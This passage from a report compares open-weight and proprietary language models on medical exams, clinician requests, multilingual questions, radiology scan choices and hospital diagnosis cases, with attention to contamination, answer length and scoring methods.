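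GPT-4 was more expensive than GPT-3.5 and scored 20 to 30 points higher on MedQA, but it gained very little on some other tasks. When rewriting research in plain language, it scored within 2 points of GPT-3.5. The group used eight Nvidia H100 processors to fine-tune LLaMA 2 and PMC-LLaMA but did not estimate the cost of running them, so the study doesn't show whether an open model was cheaper. The GPT-4 prices are long out of date. By 2026, a proprietary model could answer exam questions for well under a cent each.

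### A Spanish exam in four languages

PMC-LLaMA's medical training was in English. *MedExpQA* (Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri, 2024) tested whether the model could answer questions in other languages. It used questions from Spain's exam for doctors entering specialist training, explanations that Spanish doctors had written for each question, and translations into English, French and Italian. The test set has 125 questions in each language.

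They asked each question under six conditions. One gave the model only the question and its options. Two added passages that a search program had retrieved from medical sources, and the other three added all or part of the doctors' explanation. The table gives the average percentage correct over all six conditions, first zero-shot and then after fine-tuning on the exam's training questions. The explanations often reveal the answer, so the averages are much higher than the models would score on the exam itself.

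| Model | English | Spanish | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 57.9 / 69.3 | 46.8 / 58.7 | 46.9 / 62.7 | 46.1 / 61.6 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 52.1 / 71.1 | 43.2 / 67.6 | 42.7 / 65.6 | 45.2 / 66.5 |
| BioMistral 7B | 60.5 / 73.9 | 53.1 / 70.3 | 50.7 / 70.5 | 53.7 / 72.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.6 / 79.5 | 57.3 / 72.3 | 56.3 / 70.1 | 57.2 / 74.8 |

PMC-LLaMA scored higher than LLaMA 2 in all four languages before fine-tuning and lower in all four afterwards. Its lower scores after fine-tuning agree with the *Nature Communications* study. With 125 questions, a single score near 50% has a margin of error of almost 9 points, so most of the gaps between these two models could be due to chance. The drop from English is larger. In zero-shot testing, PMC-LLaMA scored about 11 points lower in each of the other languages, while LLaMA 2 scored 7 to 9 points lower.

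Mistral 7B, a newer general model with about half as many parameters, outscored PMC-LLaMA in every language tested, so by 2024 it was already a better choice for this kind of question.

Alonso and colleagues did not test any GPT model on the exam. The nearest evidence is from Nori and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 the Chinese-language parts of MedQA. It scored 82.2% on questions from Taiwan and 71.1% on those from mainland China, compared with 78.9% on the American questions. The questions come from different exams, so the scores don't isolate the effect of language, but they show that GPT-4 could pass a medical exam in a language other than English.

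### Open models reach GPT-3.5

By late 2023, the best open general models had roughly caught up with GPT-3.5, but not with GPT-4. Liévin and colleagues tested Codex, a proprietary OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, using majority voting. It scored 60.2% on MedQA, slightly below Llama 2 70B's 62.5%, but Llama 2 was at least 6 points behind Codex on MedMCQA. Liévin and colleagues list GPT-4's best MedQA score as 86.1%.

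Cancer specialists in Toronto found a similar ranking. In *Performance of Large Language Models on Medical Oncology Examination Questions*, Longwell, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) tested models on 147 questions at the level of a doctor finishing specialist training. GPT-4 got 125 right, GPT-3.5 got 89, Mixtral, an open-weight general model, got 87, and the medical model BioMistral got 50. The specialists wrote 20 of the questions themselves, so no model could have seen those before, and GPT-4 answered 17 of them correctly.

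The gap remained in the summer of 2024, at least for open models that a hospital could run on one machine. In *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy*, da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues (2026) gave each model 24 real cases of two parasitic infections, half Chagas disease and half visceral leishmaniasis, from a Brazilian teaching hospital. They asked in Portuguese for the five most likely diagnoses, once addressing the model as a male specialist and once as a female one. The specialist's gender made no significant difference.

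| Model | Correct disease in top five, male wording | Female wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| MEDITRON-70B | 4 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Five infectious-disease specialists also judged whether each suggestion made sense for the patient. On average, more than four of GPT-4o's five suggestions did, compared with fewer than two of MEDITRON's. MEDITRON's poor result is not surprising, because its developers had trained it mostly on English text and had advised against using it in care without further adaptation. But a clinic could get similar results if it downloaded a medical model and used the default settings, as da Silva and colleagues did.

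### The first tie with GPT-4

In the same month, a group at Harvard and two Boston hospitals tested a much larger open model, Llama 3.1 405B. In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025) gave the model 70 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published. The model had to list possible diagnoses, and two doctors scored each list from 0 to 5. The group compared the scores with GPT-4's scores on the same cases in an earlier study.

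| Result | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis on the list, 70 cases | 49 (70%) | 45 (64%) |
| Final diagnosis listed first, 70 cases | 29 (41%) | 26 (37%) |
| Final diagnosis on the list, 22 newer cases | 16 (73%) | not reported |

In one case, the correct diagnosis was a rare disease called Langerhans cell histiocytosis, which Llama listed first and GPT-4 missed. In another, the patient had syphilis of the nervous system, which GPT-4 listed tenth out of twelve and Llama left out. GPT-4 got the full 5 points because the scoring ignores where the diagnosis appears, even though a doctor working down the list would have considered nine other diseases first.

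The difference on the 70 cases had a P value of .35, so if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 35% of such studies. This is no good reason to think either model was better, but it doesn't prove they were equal, because a study this small could easily miss a real difference. If the models disagreed on a quarter of the cases, the margin of error on the 6-point gap would be about 12 points, and the true difference could be anything from a 6-point lead for GPT-4 to a 17-point lead for Llama. Reducing the margin to 5 points would have required about 380 cases.

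The 22 newer cases tested whether Llama was relying on memorized answers. The journal published them after Llama's pretraining ended in December 2023, so the model could not have learned the answers from the journal. Llama did about as well on them as on the older cases, which is reassuring, although the margin of error on 22 cases is about 19 points. There is no GPT-4 score for the newer cases, so they can't be used to compare the two models.

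GPT-4 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model. Its answers came from the earlier study, which dates from 2023, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o by August 2024. Buckley and colleagues had therefore shown that an open model could match the previous year's proprietary standard on one task, in which the model reads a summary that already contains the important findings.

They suggested that hospitals might now run such a model themselves and keep their data private. Few hospitals could have done so easily, because Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a server with eight H100 processors has only 640 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight the model would fit, but the hospital would still need the whole server.

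## How far apart are open and proprietary models in 2026?

The gap depends on the task. On US exam questions, the best open models of 2026 score about 1 point below the best proprietary ones. The gap is about 6 points on published cases and at least 10 on requests from clinicians. NAVER's KMed-31B beat every proprietary model on one test of difficult health conversations, but it lost that lead when NAVER adjusted the scores for answer length.

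### The same six tests for both kinds of model

NAVER tested KMed-31B alongside general models from other companies and published the results in November 2026. These are the scores with reasoning on:

| Model | MedQA | NEJM AI QA | JAMA Clinical Challenge | MedXpertQA (text) | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.33 | 85.13 | 88.88 | 62.29 | 69.20 | 42.26 |
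| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.41 | 85.08 | 87.71 | 59.51 | 66.45 | 36.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.54 | 85.03 | 87.80 | 71.27 | 49.32 | 23.14 |
| **Open-weight, general** | | | | | | |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code (1 trillion parameters) | 94.81 | 81.43 | 82.96 | 48.11 | 50.30 | 34.25 |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion) | 95.21 | 81.59 | 82.99 | 51.42 | 46.34 | 23.23 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 95.11 | 81.38 | 79.70 | 51.11 | 52.90 | 29.19 |
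| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 94.41 | 79.49 | 78.02 | 58.62 | 41.97 | 23.80 |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | 94.27 | 75.45 | 77.94 | 43.95 | 46.90 | 35.64 |
| **Medical** | | | | | | |
| KMed-31B | 94.38 | 79.75 | 77.86 | 58.64 | 59.18 | 51.48 |

MedQA no longer helps a hospital choose between the best proprietary model and the best open one. The proprietary model leads by 1.33 points, or about 17 questions. If the two disagree on 6% of the questions, the margin of error is also about 1.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

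The proprietary models' lead grows to 3.5 points on the Israeli specialist exams (NEJM AI QA) and 5.9 on the JAMA cases. The gap is wider for a hospital with modest hardware, because GLM-5.2, the open model with the best score on the JAMA cases, takes up 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Gemma 4 and KMed-31B need about 62 gigabytes each, but both are 11 points behind Claude Opus 5.

The models rank differently on MedXpertQA. Gemini leads the next model by 9 points, and Gemma 4 beats open models more than ten times its size and comes within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, and outsiders can't check whether its training data included similar questions.

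HealthBench Professional, which uses requests from clinicians, shows a large gap. Claude Opus 5 scored 10 points more than KMed-31B and 16 more than Qwen3.5, the best of the general open models. But Gemini scored below both Qwen3.5 and Kimi, so proprietary models don't always give clinicians better answers than open ones. If anything, the test should disadvantage OpenAI's models, because OpenAI deliberately included many conversations that were difficult for its recent models.

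KMed-31B's 9-point lead on HealthBench Hard is the only result in the table where an open model beat a proprietary one, though its weights had not yet been released. Among the general models that a hospital could download, Qwen3.8 did best, half a point below GPT-5.6 Sol.

The general open models also depend more on reasoning. With reasoning off, GLM-5.2's MedQA score fell from 95.21 to 84.66, while Claude's fell only from 96.33 to 95.85. A hospital that turned reasoning off for faster answers would therefore see an 11-point gap between two models that otherwise almost tie on this test. Gemma 4 lost little, falling to 93.08.

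### How much of KMed-31B's lead is length?

NAVER had an interest in the result because it built one of the models, and it also chose which others to include. It left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, one of the largest open-weight models of 2026. KMed-31B's training also included scored practice with simulated consultations, which was good preparation for HealthBench. NAVER graded the answers with GPT-5 mini rather than the models OpenAI had used, so its scores can't be compared with OpenAI's.

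The length of the answers matters most. NAVER published corrected scores for four models with reasoning off:

| Model | HealthBench Professional | Corrected for length | HealthBench Hard | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 50.20 | 43.10 | 41.87 | 25.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.36 | 59.08 | 38.59 | 41.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.94 | 57.76 | 38.29 | 31.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.92 | 34.17 | 22.95 | 18.50 |

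Correcting for answer length drops KMed-31B from first to third on HealthBench Hard and turns its 3-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol into a 16-point deficit. The correction rewards answers shorter than 2,000 characters, so it raises the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers averaged about 1,700. KMed-31B's averaged about 4,100. Proprietary models can also give long answers. Claude's answers on HealthBench Professional were about 5,500 characters long, judging by its corrected score, and the correction puts it behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

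NAVER didn't give corrected scores for the version with reasoning on, which scored 51.48 before correction. The correction would probably lower that score a lot too, since it lowered the conversation specialist's score by almost 19 points.

The length correction is crude because it penalizes useful questions and padding equally. A doctor who wants a full referral letter may be glad of the extra text. Still, a lead that disappears after the correction is weak evidence of better advice. The proprietary lead on HealthBench Professional depends less on length. The best proprietary model beat KMed-31B by 17.7 points before the correction and 16.0 after it.

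### Other medical models

NAVER also collected scores for other developers' medical models. An asterisk marks a score the developers reported themselves, often without saying how they graded the answers.

| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | MedXpertQA (text) | JAMA Clinical Challenge | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cura 1T (proprietary) | 36.8* | 66.2* | 60.0* | n/a | n/a |
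| Baichuan-M3 (235 billion) | 44.4* | 48.56 | 38.74 | 71.03 | 93.57 |
| Baichuan-M2 (32 billion) | 34.7* | 46.63 | 27.27 | 65.97 | 89.32 |
| Shanzhi-M1 (32 billion) | 44.7* | 37.88 | 19.32 | 57.81 | 75.43 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.79 | 40.56 | 25.7* | 63.34 | 87.7* |
| MeditronFO 27B | 24.07 | 36.20 | 18.00* | 57.01 | 77.61* |

Baichuan-M3 and Shanzhi-M1 beat Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Hard, according to their developers' figures. That skill doesn't seem to carry over to other benchmarks. When NAVER tested Shanzhi-M1 on the clinicians' requests in HealthBench Professional, the model scored 4 points below plain Gemma 4, and on MedXpertQA it got fewer than one in five questions right.

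Apart from Cura 1T, every model in this table scored below Gemma 4 on every exam test. MedGemma and MeditronFO (from the Fully Open Meditron project) answered without reasoning, which put them at a disadvantage, but Gemma 4 with reasoning off still scored 53.86 on MedXpertQA, more than twice MedGemma's score. These medical models were built on older base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their medical training, but it suggests that a hospital would do better on exam-style questions with a recent general model than with most available medical models.

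Cura 1T comes close to the leading general models, but its developers used results from HealthBench and MedXpertQA to refine its training data and choose between versions. Its scores on those tests therefore probably overstate its ability.

### Recent cases from medical websites

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) takes cases from four medical websites in English and Chinese and adds new ones every week, because models may have trained on old test questions. Its 2,756 cases were all posted since January 2023, and each has a reply from a verified doctor. A small language model turned each doctor's reply into a rubric of about six criteria, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers of 38 models.

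The researchers also reported scores for six of the models on cases from January 2026 alone, with and without a search program that looked up medical sources.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (proprietary) | 39.23 | 36.84 | 37.17 |
| Grok 4.1 (proprietary) | 28.28 | 24.21 | 27.39 |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | 25.61 | 24.54 | 25.21 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open) | 25.03 | 23.24 | 24.18 |
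| GLM-4.5 (open) | 22.46 | 16.19 | 20.45 |
| Qwen3-14B (open) | 15.45 | 8.68 | 15.47 |

GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models, 14 points above OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. But GPT-OSS 120B beat Google's proprietary Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%. Scores varied more among proprietary models than between GPT-5.2 and the better open models.

An OpenAI model got the top score, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B also checked the cases against medical sources before they were included, and its GPT-4.1 graded the answers. This could favour answers written in OpenAI's style, though it can't have helped all of OpenAI's models much, because GPT-4.1 itself scored only 13.8% and GPT-4o 5.1%.

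Of the 38 models, 32 did worse on cases posted after their training data ended. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to contamination and outdated knowledge. The newer cases may instead have been harder, which would lower most models' scores. Memorized cases don't explain the proprietary lead, because GPT-5.2 was still 13.6 points ahead of GPT-OSS on the January cases. Search helped the weaker open models most and reversed Qwen3-14B's entire drop.

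Yan and colleagues' scores only partly support their claim that general models "consistently outperform" medical ones. The medical model Baichuan-M3 finished ahead of GPT-OSS, GLM-4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although the paper's model list calls the tested version "M3 Plus", which may differ from the downloadable one. The claim fits the smaller medical models better. MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, well below Qwen3-14B, a general model about half its size.

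Each rubric comes from what one doctor chose to write, so a model can lose points for a different but reasonable plan, and a score of 39% doesn't mean that 61% of the advice was wrong. The grading is also imprecise. On a sample of 50 cases, the scores GPT-4.1 assigned had a correlation of 0.54 with those of two physicians, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging over thousands of cases removes much of the random error but not any consistent preference for one model's style.

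Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the 100 worst answers from each leading open and proprietary model. The most common fault in both groups, at 35% to 48%, was ignoring details about the patient, such as another illness that rules out the usual treatment. Missing knowledge and hallucination were rare.

### Choosing a scan

Some clinical jobs need several correct decisions at once, so small differences between models add up. When a doctor requests a scan, a radiologist decides whether to use CT or MRI, which part of the body to cover, whether and when to inject contrast dye, and how soon to do the scan. Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of structured output constraints*, gave models 100 request forms to process. A radiologist at University Hospital Bonn had written the forms to resemble real ones, including the usual abbreviations and typing errors. Two senior radiologists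 set the correct answers.

| Percentage correct | GPT-5-Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS 120B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT or MRI | 100 | 94 | 93 | 95 | 87 |
| Part of the body | 100 | 98 | 94 | 97 | 88 |
| Contrast | 95 | 87 | 88 | 86 | 73 |
| Urgency | 80 | 72 | 54 | 51 | 67 |
| All four | 76 | 53 | 41 | 40 | 31 |
| All four, in a fixed format | 53 | 66 | 40 | 41 | 34 |

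GPT-5 got all four decisions right on 76 forms, compared with 41 for the best open model. Most of that gap comes from urgency, where the models had to choose between a scan within 24 hours, within three days or later. They often treated routine requests, such as planning for an operation, as urgent. Multiplying GPT-OSS's four rates gives 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.86 × 0.51 = 0.40, which matches its overall score. Raising its urgency rate from 0.51 to GPT-5's 0.80 would increase the product to 0.63. A hospital might improve an open model's results by spelling out its own rules for urgency, but Bahaaeldin and colleagues didn't test this.

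The last row matters for a hospital that wants to feed answers straight into its scheduling software, which needs them in a fixed format. GPT-5 lost 23 points when it had to choose from set lists, and its remaining lead over the open models was small enough to be due to chance. Gemini gained 13 points and kept a clear lead, while the open models' scores hardly changed. Bahaaeldin and colleagues suggest letting GPT-5 answer freely and then converting its answer to the fixed format in a second step.

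A third-year radiology trainee got 80 of 100 forms fully right, and a first-year trainee got 19. The open models got more right than the first-year trainee but only about half as many as the third-year trainee. With GPT-5's help, the first-year trainee reached 65, although some of the gain may have come from experience between the two attempts. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 forms at one hospital and one trainee at each level.

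### Languages other than English

A group that included 23 physicians and other medical experts built *HealMed* (2026), a set of 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages. Two bilingual experts checked every translation. The group compared models' accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu with their accuracy in the other six languages, such as English and Japanese, which have plenty of text online.

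| Models | Loss of accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu (points) |
|---|---|
| Five proprietary models | 1.9 to 5.5 |
| Three medical models | 13.6 to 20.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.8 |

The proprietary models averaged 79% to 84% in the three languages, and no other model passed 60%. The average model scored 15 points lower in Swahili than in English and 29 points lower in Zulu. It scored 6 points lower in Thai, about the same drop as in Japanese and Chinese.

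Written answers followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 in the six languages and 4.35 in the other three, while the medical models scored 0.50 to 1.38 points lower in those three than in the six. Across all ten models in this part of the study, 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms, and 31% switched into another language. A patient might not be able to use such an answer even if its medical content were correct.

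The *HealMed* comparison was lopsided, however, because its proprietary models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026, while most of its open ones dated from 2024 or early 2025. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models on the same six sets of fixed-answer questions in twelve languages, including Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof. The best proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 77.25%, and the open model GPT-OSS 120B averaged 74.74%. *HealMed* didn't test GPT-OSS, so the large gap it found probably reflects which open models it included, as well as their openness.

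Yang and colleagues set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, which may have narrowed the gap they measured. They also found that nearly all the models, including proprietary ones, did significantly worse in the four African languages. Translation adds some uncertainty too. When the *HealMed* group replaced machine translations with experts' versions, scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu rose or fell by 4 to 6 points on average.

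Further training seems to help here. Yang and colleagues trained small open models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on medical questions in all twelve languages. Scores rose by nearly 40% on average over the base models, and more than tripled in the best case among the less-resourced languages. The largest gains may have come in these languages because the base models had been trained on little medical text in them.

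### The newest proprietary models

These studies all predate or leave out GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, the strongest public proprietary models in December 2026. These models appear to have no published scores on NAVER's six tests, so the current gap is unknown.

The nearest independent evidence is Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which combines several kinds of medical work into one score. Medical knowledge counts for 30% of the index, multi-step professional tasks for 25%, and reasoning over long documents for 15%, according to its *Todos los índices de capacidades*. Claude Opus 5.5, a later version of the model NAVER tested, scored 56 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54, both among the leaders. These scores can't be compared with NAVER's, but the index covers work that exam questions leave out, such as reading a long patient record.

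Proprietary models' lead may have grown since NAVER's tests. It can't grow much on MedQA, where the best models already get more than 96% right. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 was 31 points short of full marks, so newer models have far more room to improve and widen the lead there.

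## Do test scores predict how well a model answers real clinical questions?

Exam scores are a poor guide to how well a model answers real clinical questions. Twelve current models scored 31 points lower on average when researchers removed the answer options. In a randomized trial, members of the public who consulted GPT-4o or Llama 3 about a medical problem chose the right kind of care no more often than people who looked it up themselves, and they named a relevant condition less often. Working alone, both models had named a relevant condition in more than 94% of attempts.

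### The same questions without the options

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave fourteen models 3,076 exam questions: the full test sets of MedQA and PubMedQA, 1,000 questions from MedMCQA and 303 from MedBullets. They began with ordinary multiple choice. Then they withheld the options, so the model had to write its own answer. Finally, they showed the model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the question. They left PubMedQA out of the last two experiments because its options are always yes, no and maybe, which left 2,576 questions.

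Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the fourteen models, graded the written answers. A veterinarian with training in clinical reasoning reviewed 50 of its grades, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline.

The main analysis covers twelve models. These are the scores of nine of them on the 2,576 questions, with drops calculated from unrounded figures:

| Model | With options | Without options | Drop |
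|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (proprietary) | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (proprietary) | 89.6 | 60.7 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 88.9 | 60.0 | 28.9 |
| MedGemma 27B (open, medical) | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 (open) | 84.9 | 57.1 | 27.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (open) | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 4B (open, medical) | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (open) | 77.4 | 49.9 | 27.4 |
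| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 62.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 82.3 | 50.9 | 31.3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna led the best open model by 0.9 points on multiple choice and 5.9 points in the other format. Qwen 3.7 Plus, also proprietary, led the same open model by only 0.7 points in each format. Multiple choice therefore understated GPT-5.6 Luna's advantage, but not that of proprietary models in general.

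Multiple choice also made small models look closer to large ones. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger model led by an average of 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 points without them, and the gap was wider without the options in every pair. This is partly because the larger models were already near the maximum score in multiple choice and had little room to increase their lead. The widening disappears when the gap is measured in odds, which account for this limit.

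A hospital that can run only a small model could easily pick the wrong one from exam scores. Qwen 3.5 9B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 6 points when questions came with answer options, but lost to it by 3 points when they didn't. Having the six smaller models vote on each multiple-choice question didn't help either. Together they scored 85.1% across all four tests, less than the best of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored alone.

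### What the missing 31 points mean

Blind guessing explains only a little of the drop. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. To score 82.3%, it needs

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.823

which gives k = 0.764. Taking away lucky guesses would therefore cost about 6 points. Most of the other 25 must come from something else, such as ruling out implausible options or recognizing an answer that the model would not have thought of.

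Some questions also have no single answer once the answer options are removed. One MedMCQA question reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". A model could write a true statement about that tooth and still get no credit. NAVER screened out such questions when it made an open-ended version of MedQA for training KMed-31B, but Nananukul and Kejriwal used every question. The 50.9% average is therefore probably too low as a measure of the models' medical knowledge.

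The two MedGemma models had the largest drops, and Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models rely more on the answer options. Their MedBullets results don't fit that explanation well. Qwen 3.5 9B lost 35.3 points on those questions and Llama 3.1 8B lost 34.7, both more than MedGemma 27B (32.3). MedGemma 4B lost 28.4, about the average.

Another possible explanation, based on token counts, is that the models that lost most reasoned less before answering. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question in multiple choice, counting the prompt, and about 180 when it had to write its own answer. Use fell even more sharply for Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the next-largest drop in score after the MedGemmas, from about 5,700 tokens to 530. GPT-5.6 Luna's use fell only to about a third. If less reasoning caused the lower scores, a hospital could recover some of the loss by telling MedGemma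 to work through each case, though the study didn't test this.

### Have the models seen the questions before?

The reconstruction experiment tested for contamination by having models rebuild questions from their answer options alone. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, MedGemma 27B 17.9%, MedGemma 4B 15.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B 9.3%.

A model that reconstructs a quarter of the questions has not necessarily memorized them, because it can often infer a question from its options. One MedMCQA question asks for a gene-editing tool, and the answer is CRISPR. Anyone who knows what CRISPR is could guess the question from seeing it among the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, Claude rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found no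 detail that only memory could have supplied. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had been prompted not to invent patient details.

In a second, more direct check, the researchers gave each model the first half of 180 questions and asked for the rest, sometimes naming the test the question came from. Naming the test made almost no difference. The models came close to the original wording in 10 of 2,160 attempts when the test was named and in 4 of 2,160 when it wasn't. By contrast, the released PMC-LLaMA had reproduced long stretches of MedQA questions in 18% of attempts, although that test used questions its developers had deliberately trained it on.

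Most correct answers were to questions the model could not rebuild. Each model correctly answered between 55.9% and 71.0% of all questions without being able to rebuild them. Models scored higher on questions they could rebuild, by an average of 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 without, but easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to rebuild. In comparisons between models on the same question, rebuilding it was no longer linked to answering it correctly.

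Leaving out every rebuilt question lowers the twelve models' scores by only 0.8 to 1.8 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored 89.8% on all the questions and 88.6% on those it couldn't rebuild. Contamination could still have a larger effect, since a model might remember an answer without being able to rebuild the question from its four options. But these results don't suggest that memorized questions explain most of a score near 90%.

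Faulty answer keys may matter as much. All twelve models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer on 94 of these. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys and judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or open to dispute. It also rejected the keys to another 60 questions, on which the four leading models disagreed. No doctor has confirmed these verdicts. Dropping all 125 questions would raise every score by two or three points and barely change the ranking. But with this many doubtful keys, a hospital can learn very little from a one-point gap between leading models.

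### One model, four MedQA scores

The way researchers run a test can affect scores far more than contamination does. *MEDGPT-OSS* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares a new open medical model with others, including MedGemma 27B, and reports a MedQA score for MedGemma more than 20 points below the one its developer reported.

| Who tested MedGemma 27B | MedQA score |
|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 92.0 |
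| Google, as cited by NAVER | 87.7 |
| Google, in *Nature Medicine* | 86.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 66.8 |

The highest and lowest scores are 25 percentage points apart, or about 320 of the 1,273 questions. Chance accounts for at most 2 or 3 percentage points of error in each score.

Zhang and colleagues' marking is a more likely reason for the low score than their use of one answer per question, with no random variation or voting. They failed any answer that did not exactly match one of the options, on the grounds that following instructions is part of a model's ability. Warner and colleagues had found that this kind of marking fails many right answers, especially from medically fine-tuned models. Taking one answer per question can't be the main reason, because Nananukul and Kejriwal also did this with randomness turned off. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version of MedGemma that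 reads images as well as text, while Google's text-only version was trained differently.

Zhang and colleagues' PubMedQA result also suggests that their procedure lowers scores. MedGemma scored 55.8% in their test, barely more than the 55.2% a program would get by always answering "yes", but 77.4% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's. Zhang and colleagues' own model scored 70.1% on MedQA, although GPT-OSS 20B, the general model they built it from, scored 85.3% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests. Zhang and colleagues' training may have damaged the model, but a strict procedure that lowers every model's score would explain both results.

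Zhang and colleagues report that their model scores 70.1% on MedQA, 3 points higher than MedGemma. Google reports 87.7% for MedGemma, which would put Zhang and colleagues' model about 18 points behind. The first comparison is fairer because both models were tested under the same conditions, but one model may still score higher because its answers happen to fit the required format.

### Real hospital cases

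Even an exam question without answer options gives the model a summary of facts that someone has already selected as important. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston hospital's emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall).

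The researchers tested five open models with 70 billion parameters, all from the Llama 2 family: two medical models, Clinical Camel and MEDITRON, and three general ones, Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM. They could not test GPT-4 because the terms for using the records forbade sending them to outside services such as OpenAI's. In *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine*, they add that they wanted to focus on open models anyway, because of patient privacy and the secrecy of the companies behind proprietary ones.

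In the easier version of the test, the model received the patient's history, examination, blood results and scan reports all at once. Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients from the same information and got 88.8% right on average. The models scored 16 to 25 points lower, and neither medical model was significantly better than the general ones. MEDITRON, which had passed MedQA with 70.2%, diagnosed most of the cholecystitis patients with "gallstones" without mentioning the inflammation. That omission matters because an inflamed gallbladder usually needs prompt treatment, while many people live with gallstones for years.

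The harder version was closer to a doctor's work. The model started with only the patient's history and had to ask for examinations, blood tests and scans until it was ready to make a diagnosis. These are the results for all 2,400 patients:

| Model | All information given | Model asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

The two medical models could not be evaluated in this version because, without suitable instruction tuning, they could not follow the procedure for requesting tests.

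Hager and colleagues also found weaknesses that short exam questions would rarely reveal. When they gave Llama 2 Chat a blood result with its normal range, it recognized low values only 26.5% of the time and high values 50.1%. Its accuracy in diagnosing cholecystitis was 18.5 points higher with just the history and scan reports than with the complete record, so the extra information seems to have interfered with the diagnosis. Changing the order of the information moved its pancreatitis score by up to 18 points, and a doctor would have to suspect the diagnosis already to know which order would work best.

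These models date from 2023, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. Later researchers have reused the cases, sometimes in an easier form. *BRIDGE* (2025), a large collection of tests based on clinical text, supplies the history, examination and scan reports together and lists the four diseases to choose from, which makes the case a multiple-choice question again.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, kept the harder version. They built DxEvolve, software that guides a newer language model through the case and lets it consult medical guidelines. After each practice case, it also writes a short lesson, which it can look up later, about which tests to order and how to read them. On the 80 patients the doctors had seen, DxEvolve reached 90.4% and the doctors 88.8%, a difference of about one patient. The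 doctors, however, had all the information from the start.

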